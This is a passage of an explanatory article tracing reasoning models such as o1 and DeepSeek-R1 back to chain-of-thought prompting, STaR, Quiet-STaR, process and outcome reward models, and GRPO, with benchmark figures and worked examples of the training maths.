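# Reasoning models as a continuation of chain-of-thought research

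## What the continuity view claims and who disputes it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it gives its answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published both its method and its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Both systems did far better than their predecessors on hard mathematics and programming, and people soon disagreed about how new they were. The continuity view holds that reasoning models extend research on chain-of-thought reasoning that was under way by 2022. Its opponents call them a new kind of model, or a new paradigm.

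### How written steps help a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model uses the extended text to make its next prediction. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The model generates these steps one token at a time, as it does all other text.

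In 2021, Giambattista Parascandolo, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the company's GPT-3 model a word problem. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos, and the model has to find the total weight sold. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem, it worked out 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322. He showed his old slides of this example in a public talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), and pointed out that the improvement had taken no training.

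Writing out intermediate steps helps partly because it lets a model do more calculations one after another. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that the network's depth caps the number of serial steps, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises the cap to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that the benefit depends on how much the model writes. The transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, then under standard conjectures in complexity theory the transformer can recognise every pattern that a machine with a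 fixed, finite memory can recognise, which a transformer that answers at once cannot do.

Written steps also let the model store partial results, such as the 203 and the 119 in the potato problem. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments in which tokens holding partial results behaved like variables in a program, though only on two synthetic tasks and with one small model. However, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of meaningless dots could replace a readable chain of thought, so at least some of the benefit can come from extra computation alone. A model may also write a step and then ignore it, which *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists among the limits of the technique.

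Reasoning models add a stage of training to this. They are language models trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models after the base stage, Lambert simplifies the version used for reasoning to a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model's weights to favour the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. An automatic check can determine which answers are correct, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against tests.

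### What a reasoning trace looks like

OpenAI and most of its Western competitors hide the chains of thought their models write, which has made chains of thought seem more exotic than they are. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show them. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) describes the format used by GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model writes a special marker token that opens a channel named "analysis", then ordinary text, then markers that close that channel and open another named "final", where it writes the answer. Software around the model detects the markers and sends the text from each channel to a different place.

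Text also controls how much a model reasons. For GPT-OSS, the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) contains a line such as "Reasoning: low", and the model has been trained to adjust how much it writes to match. For a DeepSeek model at its highest setting, the software Ronacher examined inserts a paragraph demanding thoroughness and no shortcuts. To turn reasoning off, the same software starts the model's reply with the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model continues as if that section were already over. Models can still reason with thinking disabled. Ronacher reports older models that wrote their working into a command-line tool and sent the output to a destination that discards it.

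So in these open models, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer through the same loop, and the boundary between them is a convention the model has learned. Outsiders have had to guess whether the closed models of 2024 worked the same way.

### Three senses of "new"

People who call o1 or R1 new may mean that the ideas behind it had no forerunners, that it works differently from earlier language models, or that its gain in ability was out of proportion to any earlier gain. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, engineers can build an unfamiliar kind of system from familiar ideas, or get unprecedented results from a familiar kind of system by using far more computation in one stage of its training.

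*OpenR* (2024), an early attempt at an open framework for o1-style reasoning, calls o1 "a giant leap forward" in its introduction but also observes that the idea of chain-of-thought reasoning is not new. These statements are compatible because the first is about how much o1 improved and the second is about where the idea came from.

The question of machinery covers the design of the network, the procedure that turns its predictions into an answer, and the training that sets its weights. Developers can change any of these, and much of the disagreement over reasoning models comes from people looking at different ones.

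### The case for continuity

The continuity view dates from the day o1 was released, when Willison (2024) suggested in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* thinking of the new models as "a specialized extension of the chain of thought prompting pattern". He traced that pattern to a May 2022 paper.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, argued on his blog, antirez, in February 2025 that R1 is a pure next-token predictor with no symbolic reasoning component. He was answering critics who had dismissed language models as a dead end and now explained the progress by saying that o1 and R1 were "not just LLMs". He also pointed out that R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, reached similar ability through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate, and that a separate project, s1, trained a model to do complex reasoning with as few as 1,000 examples.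 He took both results as hints that the base model had already learned most of what reasoning requires.

Sanfilippo is right about the design of R1's network, as anyone with the weights can check, but the argument is somewhat overstated when it comes to training. Around the end of 2025, again on antirez, he wrote that reasoning models keep "the same next token target". They do still output a probability for each possible next token, but during reinforcement learning the target becomes whatever the model itself wrote on attempts that earned a reward, rather than the next word of a text somebody wrote. This changes what the model learns from, even if every component stays in place.

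Lambert locates the change in training but still supports the continuity view. He calls it "more a reallocation of the stages of training" than a new kind of reinforcement learning setup. He notes that updating a model according to whether its answer was correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and that language-model researchers had tried versions of this from 2022 on, starting with a method named STaR. According to Lambert, the earlier attempts either did not scale to the same level or improved mathematics but worsened general performance. In the same chapter, he also describes a "massive step" in performance from the end of 2024. In his view, the ideas were old and the methods mostly familiar, though allocated differently, but the gain was large. This is the easiest of the published positions to defend because it doesn't depend on the gain being small.

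### The case for a break

Ilge Akkaya, one of the researchers who built o1, takes the opposing view in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Asked how o1 works, Akkaya said that reinforcement learning had trained it to think, that it was "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs", and that the team was excited about "this paradigm shift". The interviewer had already acknowledged that the guests could say little about the method, and the only reason Akkaya gave for calling o1 different was its training. That claim is compatible with everything Sanfilippo wrote about the network.

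Noam Brown, in the same conversation, held both views. He said that o1 came out of many years of research, a lot of which came to nothing. He also expected reinforcement learning to have an impact comparable to GPT-4's "in this new paradigm". Brown saw o1's generality as new. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, also played much better when it had time to search, but its search method suited Go and would not carry over to poker, which Brown had researched earlier. o1 could use extra time in many subjects. Hunter Lightman, the third guest, had doubted that a model which just predicts token after token would ever backtrack, that is, notice a mistake and go back. Then he read outputs in which it did. He was surprised that an ordinary next-token model could behave like this, so his story supports continuity in how the models work, although it is often cited as evidence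 of a break.

The best argument for a break from *prompting* comes from the OpenAI talk in which Parascandolo showed his slides. He said that asking GPT-3 to work step by step had helped, but the chains were fragile and short, and there was little text from which to learn better ones because people seldom write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning got around this shortage by letting the model develop its own way of reasoning. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said the resulting chains were longer and of higher quality, and that the model corrected errors and changed strategy without being asked. Reinforcement learning thus lets a model practise reasoning rather than just imitate it, which prompting alone cannot do. The argument is weaker against the continuity view as a whole, since training a model on its own successful steps was also an established line of research before o1.

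Researchers outside OpenAI made stronger claims. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1 on planning puzzles within a week of its release. Their abstract attributes the phrase "a new kind of model" to OpenAI, but later in the paper they themselves describe o1 as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Their best guess was that OpenAI had added an extra phase of reinforcement learning and a new procedure at answer time that might try several chains of thought before choosing one, in the manner of AlphaGo. In a follow-up a month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) contrasted this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method had made earlier models into usable chatbots but, in their view, had not changed the procedure for generating answers.

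They were open about speculating, and they had reason to be impressed, since o1 solved many disguised puzzles on which earlier models scored close to zero. Still, a jump in scores is weak evidence about what is inside the model, and the group later gave a much plainer account. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) take R1 as their case study and describe reasoning models as transformer language models with further training. In that training, the model writes intermediate tokens and an answer, a verifier checks the answer, and an update makes sequences with correct endings more likely. By July 2026 Kambhampati was telling Quanta Magazine that "there is no extra magic". The group that made the most explicit early case for a break therefore no longer defends it as a claim about machinery. Kambhampati remains skeptical, and thinks the intermediate tokens work more like mumbling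 to jog one's memory than like reasoning. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck flatly rejects that view.

Others see a break in where the field directs its effort. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) suggests that o1 could drive two shifts, from learning by prediction towards reinforcement learning, and from scaling up training alone to also scaling up test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering). In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, ranks reasoning alongside the transformer and large-scale pre-training as one of three foundations for human-level AI. Both are judgements about importance, so they could hold even if the idea behind reasoning models is old.

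### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

All sides have argued about o1 from very little public information. The main source is OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). OpenAI reported that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, in a highly data-efficient training process. It also reported that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI did not name the algorithm or the base model, describe the training problems, or reveal where the rewards came from. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the rewards depended on the final answer alone or on each step.

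In the OpenAI talk, Hongyu Ren said that for o1-mini, the smaller model, the team had given reasoning-related data more weight in pre-training before applying the same reinforcement learning. When a listener asked whether changes in the training data might explain the improvement, Parascandolo said that the same data without the new algorithm would not have worked as well. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, again credits more reinforcement learning together with more test-time compute. Some of the highest scores in the announcement involved help from outside the model. For one mathematics result, OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. The single-answer results, which OpenAI reported separately, were already far above the previous model's, so this kind of selection cannot account for most of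 the gain.

OpenAI also withheld the chains of thought themselves. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor chains that had not been trained to look presentable. Users got a summary written by a model, and Willison complained that developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. OpenAI has not published raw chains from its flagship reasoning models since, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy.

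The evidence for o1's ancestry is therefore limited to testimony and resemblance. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) introduces o1 with citations to chain-of-thought papers from 2021 and 2022, but this lineage is an outside reading of OpenAI's blog post. Parascandolo's slides are better evidence, because he presented them as some of the ingredients he had contributed early in the project, but they cover one ingredient and come from one participant. Sanfilippo set o1 aside as private and would only say that it was "very likely the same" as R1. Any detailed test of the continuity view has to rely mainly on R1 and the published research before it, because o1 probably followed a similar path but this has not been demonstrated.

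## From prompted steps to training on the model's own steps

Researchers were training neural networks to write out their working years before anyone got the same effect from a prompt. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of how to reach the answer. They called the explanation a rationale, an older name for a chain of thought. Their network wrote a rationale before choosing an answer. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, while the comparison networks stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Most of the problems it solved took only one or two operations. The rationales had to come from existing exam material or paid crowdworkers, which made the approach expensive to extend.

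*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained large transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. It did this by changing the training text, without changing the network's architecture. For 29 + 57, the text spelled out the method taught in school: add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1. Models trained this way on sums of up to eight digits could solve some with nine and ten digits, where models without scratchpads failed completely. A model with 137 billion parameters (weights) predicted the output of small artificial Python programs 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the model did worse with a scratchpad (5%) than when answering directly (10%).

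People still had to supply correct steps for the model to copy, either by designing a format for each task or by recording what a program did as it ran. In one experiment, Nye and colleagues used essentially chain-of-thought prompting, though they didn't use that name. Without training the 137-billion-parameter model on such steps, they put four worked examples in its prompt, and its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

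### Steps from a prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google turned this into a general method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They started from few-shot prompting, in which a user places a few solved examples before the real question and the model continues the pattern. Each example normally contains only a question and an answer, but they inserted the reasoning between the two. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The reasoning given is that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is 11, and the answer, 11, comes after it. They used the same eight handwritten examples for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. They tested the method on five families of models from Google and OpenAI without training any of them.

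The effect depended heavily on size. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
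| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset) and paired with a second model to check its solutions. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often scored lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that writing steps starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model.

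They also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. When the examples contained a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA scored about the same as with no reasoning. This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment in which dots worked in place of a chain of thought, though perhaps a model needs training to use filler.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They wrote the question, then "A: Let's think step by step", and let the model continue. A second prompt repeated all of this text and added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could extract the number. With an instruction-following version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.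 Eight worked examples still did better, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The largest PaLM model improved from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. They tried 17 models in all, and the phrase again helped small ones little. It did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

The exact wording mattered a lot. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% on MultiArith, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as no phrase. With few-shot prompts, accuracy could depend just as much on who wrote the examples. On a coin-flip tracking task, Wei and colleagues got 99.6% with examples written by one of them and 71.4% with examples written by another.

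A more basic limit of prompting was that it left the weights unchanged, so a model learned nothing from the steps it wrote, whether they succeeded or failed. Kojima and colleagues saw the model reach a correct answer, continue with unnecessary steps and end on a wrong one, and prompting could not train this behavior out. Training on good chains could, but somebody would have to write thousands of them. Wei and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested that synthetic data might avoid it.

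### STaR: practising on successful attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a method for producing such data by March 2022. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. It then runs a loop:

1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
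2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and keeps only the rationales that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had managed alone.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on everything the program kept, and return to the first step with the improved model. They start each round of fine-tuning from the original weights, to avoid overfitting.

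Without the hints, a question the model never solves would contribute nothing to its training, so progress would stop once the model solved no new questions in a round.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A GPT-3 model thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers, scored 73.0%. A single round of STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

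The result on GSM8K was much less impressive. GPT-J went from 3.1% with a prompt to 10.7% with STaR, far below the 56.9% that PaLM had reached without fine-tuning. So STaR did not make up for a weak model, and the older, smaller GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic. The chains did not grow longer either. GPT-J took as many calculation steps as the human solution in a little over half of the GSM8K problems, and usually took fewer in the rest. These chains were very different from the extended, self-correcting ones that OpenAI described in o1.

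### Why the loop approximates reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary supervised training with a filter in front, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes its training objective that way. Zelikman and colleagues showed that it's also close to reinforcement learning. Suppose the model, given a question x, writes rationale r and answer a with probability p(r, a | x). Let y be the correct answer, and let 1(a = y) equal 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The quantity to maximise is the expected correctness, summed over all the rationales and answers the model could write:

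J = Σ p(r, a | x) · 1(a = y) = E[1(a = y)]

Training should move the weights in the direction that increases J fastest, which is its gradient, ∇J. Only p depends on the weights, and by the chain rule ∇p equals p · ∇ log p. Therefore

∇J = E[1(a = y) · ∇ log p(r, a | x)]

Averaging over attempts sampled from the model gives an estimate of this. The factor ∇ log p(r, a | x) is the change in the weights that makes an attempt more likely, the same change supervised training would make if a person had written the text. The other factor is the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts add nothing. Discarding them and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a policy gradient update, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A real run sums the same expression over all the questions.

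STaR departs from the exact formula in a few ways. GPT-J made one attempt per question and always picked the most probable next token, although the formula calls for random samples. Zelikman and colleagues also took many training steps on each batch of attempts. The rationales written with a hint come from a different distribution, because the model could see the answer. The researchers accepted these approximations because they let STaR run on standard training software, and left a closer study of how STaR relates to the formula for future work.

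STaR's single attempt at each question is its most important difference from reasoning models, since the training cycle Lambert describes samples several answers. Wrong attempts also get a reward of 0 and so have no effect on the weights, whereas the group-relative methods behind later systems make below-average attempts less likely. Even so, STaR already trained a model on its own chains of thought, using an outcome reward that a program could check.

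### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR filters rationales only by their final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches the correct one. With five options, as in CommonsenseQA, random guessing is correct one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely restated the question's requirement and then said that the chosen answer met it. Fine-tuning on such rationales makes the model more likely to produce them.

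Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning are a bigger problem in some tasks than in others. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found that only one or two had done so by luck, because a free numerical answer is hard to guess. They expected luck to play a much larger part in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. More random sampling also makes the problem worse. When Zelikman and colleagues used it in place of hints, the model produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic its scratchpads degenerated into nonsense and its progress stalled. Zelikman and colleagues called filtering out bad reasoning an open problem. Process rewards, which score each step, are one response to it.

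Outcome rewards have this weakness under any algorithm. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, may also suffer. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, describes severe calibration loss as common in training of this kind. That seems plausible for a method that trains a model only on its successes.

### Quiet-STaR: learning to reason from ordinary text

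STaR can only train a model on questions with known answers. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this restriction by training on ordinary web pages and treating the next few words as the answer. After every token of a passage, the model generates several short "thoughts", each between learned start and end markers. A small extra network controls how much a thought changes the model's prediction, because untrained thoughts would otherwise make the prediction worse.

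The reward for a thought is the log-probability the model gives to the words that actually follow it, minus the log of their average probability across all the thoughts at that position. A thought therefore gets a positive reward only if it helps prediction more than the average does, an idea that reappears in group-relative reinforcement learning. The researchers dropped the negative rewards, which made training more stable, so the method, like STaR, learned only from its better attempts. One useful thought, in the middle of a chemistry answer about how magnesium nitride forms, stated that the reaction begins with magnesium. This made the next words, about heating the metal, easier to predict.

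Zelikman and colleagues trained the language model Mistral 7B this way on mathematical web pages. Its accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, although it had not trained on either benchmark. The gains were larger when the model generated longer thoughts. Training on more general web text raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The model became hardly any better at predicting the average word, and the improvement was concentrated in difficult words.

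This takes a lot of computation. With thoughts of twelve tokens, a passage of 256 tokens requires about 3,000 tokens of thinking for each set of thoughts, mostly for words that don't need any. The method could not decide in advance where a thought would be useful. Visible steps were also far more effective than hidden ones. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, the original Mistral model scored 40.6% when it wrote out its reasoning eight times and took the majority answer. Adding the quiet thoughts raised this to 47.7%, so the two techniques work together.

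*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) continued this idea. It trains a model in stages, from easier to harder forms of reasoning, and uses reinforcement learning in the last stage to return it to plain next-token prediction without thought tokens. This addresses the extra computation that thought tokens require, but one successor is weak evidence of a wider revival of reinforcement learning during pre-training. R1 was instead trained on problems with checkable answers.

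### Did o1 descend from STaR?

The best-known evidence that it did is a news story from two months before o1 came out. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) revealed a secret project, formerly called Q\*, that observers generally believe became o1. In the full text, republished by TechCentral, a source with knowledge of the matter said that Strawberry was similar to STaR. A source also described it as a special way of training a model after pre-training. The internal document Reuters had seen described what Strawberry should achieve but not how. Noah Goodman, who co-created STaR but had no affiliation with OpenAI and no knowledge of Strawberry, told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human level.

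The link therefore rests on a comparison made by an anonymous source. It deserves some weight because the source spoke before the release and the description fits what OpenAI later said about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. But "similarities" could mean anything from the same algorithm to the general idea of a model learning from its own successful attempts.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 prompting paper, also later moved from Google to OpenAI and worked on o1. That paper involved no training, so his move connects o1 with chain-of-thought prompting but is not evidence of a connection with STaR. OpenAI did not need Wei to bring the idea, since Parascandolo had been asking GPT-3 to work through problems there in 2021.

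OpenAI could also have arrived at a loop like STaR's independently. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as their inspiration, a reinforcement learning technique from 2017 in which a fast player learns to imitate a slower, stronger one and then helps to produce the next round of examples. They also cite work by Stanislas Polu, Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI, who had already built on expert iteration to train a language model to prove formal theorems. o1 and STaR may therefore resemble each other because both derive from expert iteration. Which account is right matters little to the continuity view, because both begin with research that was in print by March 2022.

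## From rewarding steps to rewarding answers

STaR used final answers to decide which chains of thought a model should learn to write. A few months earlier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had used final answers to train a second model to judge solutions. They observed that a language model could not correct its own errors partway through a solution, so one mistake could ruin the rest. They estimated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the GSM8K problems.

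Their alternative was a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. They fine-tuned a generator on human-written solutions and sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They then labelled each sample as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone and trained the verifier on those labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, and it set the GSM8K record that PaLM later beat.

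With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to 400 and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues thought that a wider search eventually found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. A learned judge has the same weakness when a model trains against it, which later influenced DeepSeek's choice of rewards.

### The first comparison of process and outcome feedback

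Labels based on final answers don't show where a solution went wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested whether feedback on the steps would work better, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. An outcome reward model, like Cobbe's verifier, learns from final answers, while a process reward model learns from judgements of individual steps. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers also counted training on human-written solutions as process feedback, because it shows the model every step.

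They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| Training of the model | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
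|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-style filter | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR-style filter | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

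Final answers were enough to get nearly the same accuracy, and they require only a few tokens of labelling per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But the reasoning was worse. One model trained with the STaR-style filter found the right number of face masks for two days after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed, so the 19.8% trace error could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the small differences in the lower rows mean little.

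The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its scores agreed more often with the human step labels (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

GPT-J trained with the STaR procedure had got 89% of GSM8K problems wrong. In this paper, the same procedure reached an error rate of 23.5% with a stronger base model and majority voting. The last row of the table comes from reinforcement learning on process rewards. At every step, the system generated 96 candidates, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The model then trained on the finished solutions. Researchers had therefore tried both kinds of reward in training by November 2022.

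### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a better model, harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models fine-tuned from the GPT-4 base model and competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions were wrong because the researchers kept choosing wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, each of which had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

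The process reward model outputs a probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 gets 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give it a low score. Using the lowest step score instead of the product worked almost as well (77.6% against 78.2%).

To test the reward models, the researchers had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and checked the answer in the solution each model scored highest. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote, and both were well behind the process reward model, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process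 reward model got 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The outcome reward model beat majority vote overall only because of the competition problems, and did worse than majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics.

This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and all the small reward models trained on the same solutions. Process labels again gave better results, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near-tie in DeepMind's earlier study to the small number of step labels it used.

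Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to select among finished solutions. They said they did not try to improve the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, with reinforcement learning, though they called this "a natural next step". They did fine-tune the generator on sampled solutions with correct final answers, which resembled a single round of STaR, but they did this to teach it the format. The paper is therefore good evidence that step labels improve a reward model, but it doesn't show that training a generator with step rewards improves its reasoning.

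### GRPO and rewards for correct answers

Other researchers continued to train models directly on answer correctness. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) presents TRICE, which keeps a rationale for each question and replaces it when the model samples a new one that reaches the right answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) rewarded only the final answer but still estimated each step's contribution by having the model finish the solution several times from that point and counting the successes. They found that most steps made little or no difference. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the general approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking function replaces a learned reward model.

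R1's algorithm came from DeepSeek's own earlier work on mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as a cheaper form of PPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. It then reinforces whatever does better than predicted. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

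A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. It trains on all eight answers, whereas a STaR-style filter would train only on the two correct ones, with equal weight.

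The advantages also depend on how hard the question is for the model. If seven of the eight answers are correct, each of those gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves such groups out of training. GRPO with answer rewards still has STaR's problem. Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the full +1.73, and a good step in a failed attempt gets −0.58 like the rest of the attempt.

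In 2024, Shao and colleagues still scored answers for GRPO with a learned reward model rather than automatic checks. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rewarding each step worked better than rewarding only the whole answer. Both versions beat a method that only reinforced correct answers, which the researchers took as a sign that it helps to weight answers differently and to penalise bad ones. For their main 7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 64 answers per question, and GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

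### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero combined GRPO with a much simpler reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. A short template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on the content of the reasoning: an accuracy reward based on an automatic check of the answer, and a format reward for using the tags properly.

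Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question. Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million answers, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

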